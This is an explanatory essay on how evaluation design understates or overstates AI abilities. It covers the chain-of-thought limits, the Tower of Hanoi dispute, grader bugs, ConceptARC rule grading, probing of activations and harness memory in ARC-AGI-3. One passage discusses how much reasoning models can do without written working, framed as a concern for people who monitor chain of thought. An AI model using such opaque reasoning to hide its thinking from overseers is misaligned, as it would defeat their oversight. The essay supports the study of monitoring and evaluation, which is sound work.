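Someone who tested Llama 3 only by asking it questions would think that it had learned almost no grammar in most languages. Gemma 4 scores higher when asked than when measured by probabilities, because further training lowered its probability score more. That score fell 9.5 points from 85.6%, while the score from asking fell 2 points from 84.4%.

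Some of that 9.5-point drop may come from the test. Chen and Jumelet scored the original model on bare sentences but put the same sentences in a chat format for the trained model, and a sentence without context is unusual in a chat. When they introduced each sentence with a line in English naming its language, the trained model's score rose from 76.1% to 79.8%. Comparing probabilities is therefore also a channel that can understate what a model knows.

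In languages with little text on the web, the gap was often small only because both methods gave scores near chance.

Neither method is always better, so it is sensible to use both. But a tester shouldn't count an item as known whenever the model gets it right with either method, because a model that guessed blindly on both would then score 75%.

### Answering without written working

Many tests require the answer at once, as a single letter or number, which limits how much a model can compute before answering. To produce a token, a language model passes information through a fixed number of layers, each of which uses the results of the one before. It can do many computations in parallel within a layer, but it can't feed the last layer's results back into the first. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the model reads that token as input when it produces the next one.

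Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and a model reads a list of shuffles and must say where the ball ends up. Each step is easy if the model can write down the order of the cups after every shuffle. But if it must answer immediately, it has to combine all the shuffles within its fixed number of layers, and it will probably fail if the list is long enough.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that a model with fixed depth that calculates with a fixed number of digits can't track how five objects are shuffled, for lists of every length, if it answers at once. The same kind of model can do so with enough written steps. More generally, *T* written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can solve. Li and colleagues also trained small models on problems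 of this kind and found that written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

A test that allows "one sentence of reasoning" can still be too restrictive for long problems. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that reasoning steps add little to what a transformer can compute if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but add more if it grows in proportion to the length.

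These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so a tester can't use them to work out which problem will be too long for a particular model. Today's models can do many steps in a row before writing anything. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated that the longest chain of basic operations behind one token is at most 4,490 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 in the largest. A multiplication or an addition counts as one operation, so a single step of reasoning may take many operations.

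In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) had three open models answer the same questions both directly, usually within 32 tokens, and with up to 2,048 tokens of working. Working raised scores by 54 to 68 points on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, but by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on the school science questions in ARC.

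The benefit grew with the number of steps in the problem. These are the GSM8K results for Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Steps in the problem | Number of problems | Answer only (%) | With working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

The last row has only 14 problems, but the pattern is clear without it. The models scored between 69% and 95% on MMLU and ARC under the same short limit, so the limit didn't simply cut off their answers. The models also hadn't just memorised worked solutions to familiar problems, because writing out their working still raised scores by 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush used a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers.

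So a maths test that doesn't let a model write out its working can miss most of what the model can do, while a test of factual knowledge loses little by asking only for the answer. But writing out working can also lower a score. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, it raised Qwen-2.5-32B's score by 23 points but lowered the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B's from 74.4% to 45.7%. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop.

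Some tests forbid written working because they are meant to measure what a model can do without it. People who monitor AI systems often read the working for signs of trouble, so they need to know how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* measures this as the time a person would need to solve a problem that the model gets right half the time when it answers immediately. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that time was 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling every nine months, according to LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), a podcast that carried the post. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the 3.5 minutes is approximate.

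### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

An answer can also be too long. A well-known dispute over this began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

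In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every move for this and three other puzzles. They collected 25 answers from each model at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked the moves with a simulator. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write out less of their working, though they were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

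Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The clearest objection concerns the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat without any actor being left with someone else's agent. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases, so the models' scores of zero on them are not evidence about ability, though their failures on smaller, solvable versions still are.

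Lawsen's other main objection was that the lists of moves were too long for the models' token limit. At about ten tokens per move, twelve disks need around 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, which is over the limit. But most models collapsed before nine disks, and a nine-disk list takes only about 5,000 tokens. In the first version of the reply, Lawsen made the limit look much tighter by assuming that models rewrite the whole list at every step. He corrected the calculation after commenters pointed out the mistake.

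The corrected reply argues instead that models stop early even when they have room to continue. In a replication by a Twitter user, one answer broke off after explaining that the pattern continues and that writing it all out would take too long. Stopping early would account for some failures, and anyone with the outputs can count them, because a list that breaks off looks different from one with an illegal move. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of an illegal move. Qwen3-4B, a small model, started a seven-disk puzzle correctly, illegally moved disk 5 onto disk 3 at move 23, continued with invalid moves, and wrote at move 63 that it had finished. The full list would have taken well under 2,000 tokens, so length limits did not cause this failure.

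Long lists can't explain failures on the other puzzles either. In one of them, the solver swaps the positions of red and blue checkers, and even 20 checkers take only 120 moves. The reply objects to Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, for a different reason. The instructions asked for the shortest solution, which is very hard to find, but the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions may have worked on a harder problem than the one the test scored.

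### Changing the form of the answer

Lawsen then asked several leading models of the time to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

This shows less than it seems to. To move a stack of disks, you move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the rest on top of it. A program can express this rule in a few lines that work for 3 disks or 15, and the solution is in many programming textbooks. The models could evidently produce the method, but the computer carried out the 32,767 moves needed for 15 disks, which was the part the models had failed at. Shojaee and colleagues had found that models didn't benefit from being given an explicit method, which also suggests that lacking the method wasn't the main obstacle.

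A closer match would leave the moves to the model but shorten each answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) does this by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages. Working in stages should help if a model fails because it loses its place in long lists or stops before finishing them. It won't help much if the model makes occasional mistakes throughout the list, because the total number of moves is the same.

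Even rare errors can make a long answer likely to contain a mistake. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of listing all 1,023 moves for ten disks correctly is 0.999^1023, or about 36%.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a faultless list |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

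The score falls from 88% to 2% with five more disks, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. A sudden collapse in the score therefore doesn't have to mean that the model reasons differently about large puzzles. The models in the study collapsed with fewer disks, but slightly lower reliability could explain that. At 99.1% per move, the chance of a faultless eight-disk list is only 10%.

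Real mistakes aren't so evenly spread. A model may make more of them on certain kinds of move, or go back to fix an error. The calculation also can't explain why the models wrote less working as the puzzles got harder. That drop remains some of the best evidence that something other than the length of the answer was wrong.

### Is faultless execution the ability?

Whether the test was unfair depends on what Shojaee and colleagues wanted to show. If the claim is that models can't work out how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, then requiring 1,023 faultless moves is an auxiliary demand. Most people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake at some point if they had to write out that many moves, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand it.

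If the claim is that models can't reliably carry out a long procedure without help, then faultless execution is the ability being tested, and asking for a program instead would no longer test it. Testing this is reasonable, since someone who wants a model to update a thousand customer records one by one needs to know how often it will make a mistake. But they would learn more from the error rate per step than from the share of perfect runs, and in practice they would let the model check its work or write a program.

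Shojaee and colleagues made claims of both kinds. Their results are decent evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long, exact procedures, but much weaker evidence that those models couldn't reason about the puzzles. Neither conclusion applies to the leading models of late 2026 without new tests.

### Strict formats

Many tests require an answer in a form that a program can read, such as JSON, a notation that puts each piece of information in a labelled field. A model capable of answering correctly can still lose points. It may leave out a bracket, so that the program rejects the whole response. The format may also require the model to answer before it has written any reasoning, as when the "answer" field comes before the "explanation" field. Swapping the two fields can then make as much difference as allowing or forbidding written reasoning.

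Researchers have disagreed about whether strict formats harm reasoning in other ways. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Will Kurt, of the software company .txt, replied that the prompts for the two conditions had not been equally good. When he matched the prompts more closely, structured answers were at least as good as free ones. Prompts alone can produce a large gap, as they did when the models in Sun and colleagues' image tests skipped the working.

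To find out why a required format lowers a model's score, a tester can use the same approach as in the reading control. The model first answers freely, then converts its own answer into the required format. Suppose it scores 82% with free answers, 80% after converting them, and 71% when it has to use the format from the start. Of the 11 points lost, only 2 come from trouble with writing the format. The other 9 come from having to solve the problem while using the format, and the first thing to try is adding a field for working before the answer field.

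A company whose product needs JSON could gain about 9 points by adding the second step.

### Right answers marked wrong

Even when the model answers correctly in the right format, the scoring program may mark the answer wrong. The program has to find the final answer in the output and compare it with the correct one. A simple program may treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different, or mistake a number in the middle of the working for the final answer. In 2025, Hugging Face rescored the maths results on its public leaderboard of open models with a more flexible checker, Math-Verify, because the old one had rejected many correct answers. The rescoring changed the ranking of the models.

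Such errors can badly distort a study's conclusions, as they did in an early draft of Kurtulush's study. The scoring program for multiple-choice questions took the first capital A, B, C or D that stood alone in the output. When a model discussed the options in order before choosing one, the program recorded A whatever the model finally chose. Such discussions appear in a model's working, so the draft reported that working greatly harmed performance on MMLU and ARC. The harm disappeared when Kurtulush corrected the program to look for the final answer.

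The programming test had a different bug. The scoring program left an end-of-turn marker in the model's answer, which caused a Python syntax error. Qwen-2.5-32B appeared to solve 15.9% of the problems without working through them first, but it solved 62.2% once the marker was removed. The benefit of working through the problems fell from about 70 percentage points to 23. With both bugs fixed, 9 of the study's 15 differences were statistically significant, down from all 15.

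Both bugs affected one condition more than the other, which makes them especially misleading in a comparison of channels. If an error lowers both versions' scores by 5 points, the gap between them stays roughly the same, but if it lowers only one score, it creates a 5-point gap between versions that perform equally well.

Scoring errors can also raise a score. A program that accepts an answer if the right number appears anywhere in the output will give points to a model that mentions the number and then rejects it. The more flexible the program, the more important it is to check the answers it marks as right.

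### A short checking procedure

Before blaming a low score on the model, a tester can do the following:

1. **Read failed outputs.** Take a random sample of at least 50 from each version of the test and sort them into wrong answers, right answers that the program missed, answers that break off, and refusals to answer. Check a sample of the passes too. If an item defeats every model, make sure that it has a solution.
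2. **Relax the format.** Run the same items again with room for working and a free choice of how to write the answer. If the answers are very long, ask for them in stages. Keep everything else the same, including the grader.
3. **Rescore.** Fix the scoring program and apply it to all the saved outputs from every version, not just those that looked suspicious.

If the program can't be fixed, the samples still give an estimate of the true score. Suppose that a model passes 600 of 1,000 items. In a sample of 100 failures, 15 turn out to be right, and in a sample of 100 passes, 2 turn out to be wrong. The corrected score is

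60% + (40% × 0.15) − (60% × 0.02) = 64.8%

Checking only 100 of each leaves an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from the failures, so checking more of them would narrow it fastest.

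## Grading what the system worked out apart from its final answer

Sometimes a tester can't switch to a better channel. A test of how well a model reasons about pictures can't replace the pictures with text, and it may still need an exact answer that a program can check. The tester can then also ask for an intermediate result, such as the rule the model proposes, and grade it separately. A model that finds the right rule but makes a mistake in applying it has done part of the task, and the final answer alone doesn't show this.

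### Puzzles with coloured grids

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used this method on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. There are 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside or same and different. Their designers meant them to be easy for people.

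The study tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the text version, each grid was a block of digits, with a different digit for each of ten colours. In the image version, the models saw the coloured grids. In both versions, the models had one attempt to give a rule in plain language and a finished grid in digits.

At medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right from text and 5.6% from images. Claude scored 60.2% and 5.2%, and Gemini 66.0% and 4.2%. Letting the models write and run Python code raised o3's image score to 29.2%, but Claude's only to 6.9% and Gemini's to 5.8%. People, who saw the images and drew their answers with an editing tool, got 73% right.

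The team then graded each rule by hand as the one the designers intended, an unintended rule that still fitted the examples, or wrong. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles and produced the correct grid on 29.2%. The corresponding figures were 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude, and 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini. All three differences are too large to be luck.

Comparing these totals understates how often the intended rule came with a wrong grid, because some right grids came with other rules. o3 gave the intended rule but a wrong grid on about 19.5% of the puzzles, and a right grid without the intended rule on about 9%. The last two columns below follow from the study's breakdown of o3's rules.

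| o3 at medium effort | Right grid (%) | Intended rule (%) | Right grid when it gave the intended rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.1 | 54.6 | 97 |
| Text with Python | 75.6 | 57.3 | 96 |
| Images | 5.6 | 30.4 | 10 |
| Images with Python | 29.2 | 40.0 | 51 |

Without Python, o3 scored 71.5 points lower with images than with text when graded on correct grids, but only about 24 points lower when graded on finding the intended rule. Images made it harder for o3 to find the rule, and much harder to turn the rule into a correct grid. Its 5.6% grid accuracy with images therefore badly understates how often it understood the puzzle.

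Many of the wrong grids had the wrong dimensions, objects slightly out of place, or colours matched to the wrong digits. When the models were given images and could use Python, Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 49% of the o3 answers they could assess, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The colour mistakes come partly from the answer format. In the text version the colours are already digits, but in the image version the model has to convert them, so the two versions differ in output as well as input.

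This method works only if the model used the rule it stated. The team found that, apart from visual errors, the grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of cases in every condition they examined. That is good evidence that the model used the rule, although it could also have chosen a grid first and then written a rule to fit it.

### Right grids from the wrong rule

When the tasks were given as text, grading the rules showed that correct grids could overstate what a system had worked out. When o3 could use Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

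In one puzzle, the solver has to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest of them. This happened to give the right answer. But the digits are an arbitrary code for the colours, so the rule would fail if the same row were coded differently, and a person looking at the picture could never have come up with it.

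So the grid score can overstate or understate how often a model found the intended concept. Digits contain clues that can lead to a right grid without the concept, an example of Messick's irrelevant easiness. Images cause mistakes that spoil the grid even when the model has found the concept. These errors also affect comparisons between models. In text with Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right and Claude got 55.0%, but both stated the intended rule on about 57% of the puzzles.

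Whether the text score of 75.6% overstates o3's ability depends on the claim being tested, as it did in the letter-string dispute. Beger and colleagues want to know whether models use the abstractions that people use, and the score is too high as a measure of that. It is too low as a measure of how often o3 can find any rule that fits the examples, since o3 did so on about 86% of the text puzzles. Many of those rules gave the wrong result on the new grid, which is a good reason to care whether o3 found the intended rule.

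The comparison with people is less certain than the other results. The graders couldn't classify the rules for 19% of people's correct grids, and nobody collected rules for their wrong grids. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be 26%, about the same as o3's, instead of 7%. That is unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 7%. People also didn't see the digits, so we don't know whether they would have used the same shortcuts.

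Grading a rule takes judgement. When four graders independently classified 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 85% of the time on average. The models' rules also varied between runs. o3 attempted 48 puzzles three times each, and its three rules fell into the same class for only 54% of the puzzles, although the overall percentages were stable. The results therefore describe tendencies over many puzzles and are little help in predicting what a model will do on a particular one.

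All three models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using the original ARC puzzles on which ConceptARC is based. Its accuracy was 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% when symbols such as "!" and "?" replaced them. They suspect that the model had become too used to the digits in training. But rows of punctuation might also be inherently harder to work with, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

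A tester copying this method should ask for the rule as part of the answer and have people grade the rule without seeing the grid, so that a correct grid doesn't make them more generous. The results should include how often each kind of rule came with a correct grid and how often with a wrong one, since the table above couldn't have been made without those counts.

### Reading a model's internal activations

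Some abilities don't produce anything that the model can write down. A model may be sensitive to grammar, for example, but unable to state the rules. Researchers can instead examine its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes an input.

Researchers usually do this with a *probe*, a small program trained to predict something from the activations. To build one for grammar, they run many sentences through the model, record its activations at the end of each, and label each sentence as correct or incorrect. They train the probe on most of the sentences and test it on the rest. If it does much better than chance on the new sentences, the activations contain information that helps tell good grammar from bad.

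*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compared probing with the two ways of testing grammar that Hu and Levy had used. On sentence pairs that tested syntax, six small models averaged 56.1% when asked which sentence was better, while probes of their last layer reached 97%. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences generally gave scores in between.

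He and colleagues also tested meaning, with pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". All three methods gave lower scores for meaning than for grammatical form, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the choice of method. After further training to follow instructions, the models did much better when asked about form, but their probe scores hardly changed. This suggests that the training helped them use information they already had.

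He et al. go further and suggest treating the probe's result as the ground truth about a model's competence. That is too strong, because the probe was trained on hundreds of labelled sentence pairs of the same kind as those in the test, while the model had to answer without any examples. Some of the 97% may therefore reflect grammar the probe learned from those pairs.

### Probes that learn the task

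Suppose a model's activations recorded only which words a sentence contained. A powerful probe could still score well by learning from the labels that "cats annoy" is right and "cats annoys" is wrong, even though the model had worked out nothing about grammar. The pixels of a photograph also contain most of the information needed to judge which of two objects is closer. A large network can learn to extract this information, but that doesn't mean the image file can judge distance.

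Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe has to identify whether each word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the *control task*, the researchers give each word a fixed, arbitrary label ("dog" is always 4 and "run" is always 11), so the probe can only memorise the labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If it gets 97% on the real task and 60% on the control, its selectivity is 37 points. If it gets 95% on the control, the 97% is weak evidence about the model, because the probe can learn almost any set of labels.

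*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add up the results, tend to be selective by this check, while more complex probes often aren't.

Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because accuracy on arbitrary labels depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that replacing a trained language model with a random one sharply reduced accuracy on the control task. A probe might therefore have low selectivity because the model represents each word very clearly, which makes any set of labels easy to memorise.

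A control also has to match the shortcut the probe might take. In one control, He and colleagues replaced each sentence's activations with random numbers and trained the probe on those. If *r* is the probe's score on the random numbers, they multiply its real score by (2 − 2*r*). A probe that scores 95% on the activations and 60% on random numbers would get an adjusted score of 76%. This catches some flaws in the data, but random numbers contain no information about the sentence's words, so it can't show how much grammar the probe could learn from the words alone. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would test that better.

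*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a well-matched control. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore checked whether each probe could separate successes from failures at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis could.

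A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each of its probes 1,000 times on shuffled answers to see what scores chance would produce. When a probe trained on the real answers did no better, the paper concluded only that this kind of probe had recovered little, since the information might be there in a form the probe couldn't use.

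### Facts that a model doesn't state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test whether models encode more facts than they output. It measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one scored higher.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are right, and the four wrong answers include BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. Matching each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 was more likely to write the right answer than the wrong one in three of them. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, the right one scored higher in five. A linear probe scored the right answer higher in all eight.

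The study used about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the probe scored 40% higher (in relative terms) than the best method based on the model's output. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions and removed overlaps with the test, so it is unlikely to have learned the facts themselves. But it might have learned something about the form of right answers. The right answers in its training matched the spelling in a database exactly, and the researchers took the right answers they added to the test from the same database. The wrong answers were the model's own guesses. This could account for some of the gap.

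Recognising an answer is also different from producing it. Letting the probe choose from each model's 1,000 answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to every list that lacked it. So most of the improvement required someone who already knew the answer to supply it.

Changing the channel can bring out some hidden facts without a probe. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage that led up to the fact and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. They then removed the passage and asked four questions, two of which reversed the fact. A model might know where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

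By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't recall 25–33% of them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored after one success out of two, but counted as known only if the model got all four questions right. But reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models had failed to recall directly. The definitions can't explain that improvement, because the questions and the standard were the same with and without reasoning.

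### Vision models that don't use what they hold

A typical vision model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write the answer. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared four encoders with complete models built around them. In one task, the first picture has one marked point and the second has four, and the model must say which of the four marks the same spot as the first. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its numbers for the first point with those for each of the four options and chose the closest match.

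With the DINOv2 encoder, this direct comparison was right 81.9% of the time, while the complete model scored 17.0%, which is worse than guessing. The encoder alone did better than the complete model in all 24 combinations of four encoders and six tasks. The complete models also gave much the same spread of answers when they received a blank image. Only one of the six tasks needed a trained readout. The other five used a fixed formula, which could not have learned the task.

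That deals with the usual objection to probes, but the comparison still favours the encoder. The researchers gave the formula the positions of the marked points, while the complete model had to find the labels in the picture. They also supplied the method, looking for the closest match. The result shows that the encoder holds the information and that the complete model fails somewhere between receiving it and answering.

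Fu and colleagues found that the information was generally still present well into the language model. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples barely helped. When they trained different parts of the model on 5,000 examples of each task, training the language model usually helped most. A possible explanation, from *VLMs Need Words* (2026), is that these models work best when they can name what they are looking for, but an arbitrary point on a surface often has no name.

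*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) found that in a third of the questions on one test of art style, the model held the right information but didn't use it in its answer. But the paper also found that an encoder did worse on all six tasks tested after developers had trained it to work with a language model. That part of the loss is information the complete model no longer has, rather than information it has but doesn't use.

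### Does unused information count as an ability?

A system can contain the information a task requires without being able to do the task. A photograph, for example, contains information about distance but can't judge it. If having an ability means succeeding in suitable circumstances, the complete models lacked the ability to match points. They failed even with tuned prompts, although their encoder contained the information they needed. The encoder combined with the researchers' formula could do the task, but that combination is a different system from the complete models.

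How much help a model needs to use the information is evidence of whether it already had the ability. If a different prompt or some time to reason is enough, as with many of the facts in the study by Calderon and colleagues, it did. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that vision models often focus on the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. Masking the rest of the image, a slightly larger change than a new prompt, made them more accurate without any training. This is also good evidence of an existing ability, although the masking may have partly selected the relevant region for the model.

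Training can add an ability as well as reveal one, which makes the question harder. According to *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025), activating existing pathways in a vision model was enough for tasks about what things are, but tasks about complex relations between things required changing the model's core weights, so the model may have learned something new. The training by Sun and colleagues is easier to interpret because their model learned to answer image questions from its own solutions to the typed versions.

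Researchers can also test whether a model uses a piece of information by deleting it from the activations and seeing whether the answers change. If they don't, the model may still have used another copy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing the one pattern a probe relies on doesn't show whether the model needs the information. Researchers should train a new probe afterwards to check that the information is gone.

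The ConceptARC rules are better evidence of ability than any of these probes, because o3 worked out the rules and stated them itself. A company that wants to know how its product will perform can ignore information the model never uses, but someone estimating the most harm a model could do sometimes can't. If the model's weights are public, a user can train a probe to pick out its best answers or retrain the model on a few thousand examples as Fu and colleagues did, though a user who can only send it messages can't do either.

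## Memory, tools and interfaces in tests with many steps

A language model keeps nothing from one step to the next by itself, so in a test with many steps it can use only what the harness includes in its input at each step.

A typical input consists of the standing instructions, a record of the session so far, the latest observation (such as a screenshot) and a list of available actions and tools. The model replies with an action. Reasoning models produce their reasoning separately from this reply, so a harness may add the reply to the record and discard the reasoning.

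Suppose a model is playing an unfamiliar game. At step 12, it works out that the third key turns a block, that the block has to match a shape in the corner, and that two more turns will make them match. It replies "key 3". If the harness keeps only the replies, the input for step 13 shows that the model pressed key 3 but not why. The model has to work out the rules again and may get them wrong.

Information can also be lost when the record of the session becomes too long for the model's input. Some harnesses then drop the oldest entries, which may include the moves that revealed what the third key does. Others use *compaction*, which replaces the old part of the session with a summary. A summary can also leave out something important, but it may preserve what the model has learned.

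A tester can check for both losses by pausing a run at step 40 and asking the model what it learned in the first ten steps. If it can't answer, its later failures may come from the harness.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3, the best-documented case, is a set of 135 small video games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules that the player discovered in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed.

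Nothing in a game moves until the player acts, so there is no penalty for slow reasoning. But a player who forgets what a key does has to use another move to find out.

The score depends on the number of moves. For each completed level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure comes from a fairly good player, the upper median of those who completed the level. If that person needed 10 actions, the scores are as follows:

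| AI actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 15 | 44% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 50 | 4% |

ARC Prize stops the model after five times the human number of actions, so if a human needs 10, a model that would have finished in 51 scores zero. It squares the ratio of human to model actions to penalise trial and error, but this makes the score a poor guide to how much a new harness improves play. If a model cuts its actions from 20 to 12, a 40% reduction, its score nearly triples.

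Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A harness that drops old observations hurts performance most late in a game, when the record is long, so the model loses points on the levels that are worth the most.

ARC Prize divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Scores on different sets aren't directly comparable, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. In its technical report, it called the public games easier than the private ones, but its *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

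### From under 1% to 38%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's April report, which used a different human baseline, put Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first with 0.5%. ARC Prize later examined 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which also scored under 1%. It attributed their failures to three systematic reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

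In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. Anthropic's Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, so a better model could score much higher with ARC Prize's set-up. However, Opus 5 may have had relevant practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the games' format became public. On a different, private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor.

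OpenAI found Sol's 7.8% suspicious and examined ARC Prize's harness, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Pokémon is a weak comparison, since the web has many guides to it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the low score on the harness, which discarded all of the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

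A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the limit of 175,000 characters allows at most 42 frames. ARC Prize mentions one level that takes a person 50 actions. A model that also took 50 actions would lose the beginning of the level before reaching the end.

OpenAI reran Sol on the public games with its reasoning retained and with compaction instead of dropping messages. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. With these changes, Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

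This is good evidence that the original harness understated Sol's ability, even though it comes from OpenAI, whose model scored badly. The model was the same, and neither setting gives it any information about the games. OpenAI also trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and uses both settings in its own products, so ARC Prize's harness put Sol in an unfamiliar situation as well as depriving it of information.

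OpenAI changed both settings and published only the combined result, so the experiment doesn't show which setting mattered more. Two more runs, each changing only one setting, would separate their effects.

The scoring formula also exaggerates the improvement. If Sol had completed every level at a constant rate, a score of 13.3% would mean taking 2.7 times as many actions as the human baseline, and 38.3% would mean taking 1.6 times as many. The higher score would therefore require about 41% fewer actions. This calculation only illustrates how the scale works, because some of the actual gain came from levels that Sol had previously failed to finish. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored about 48%.

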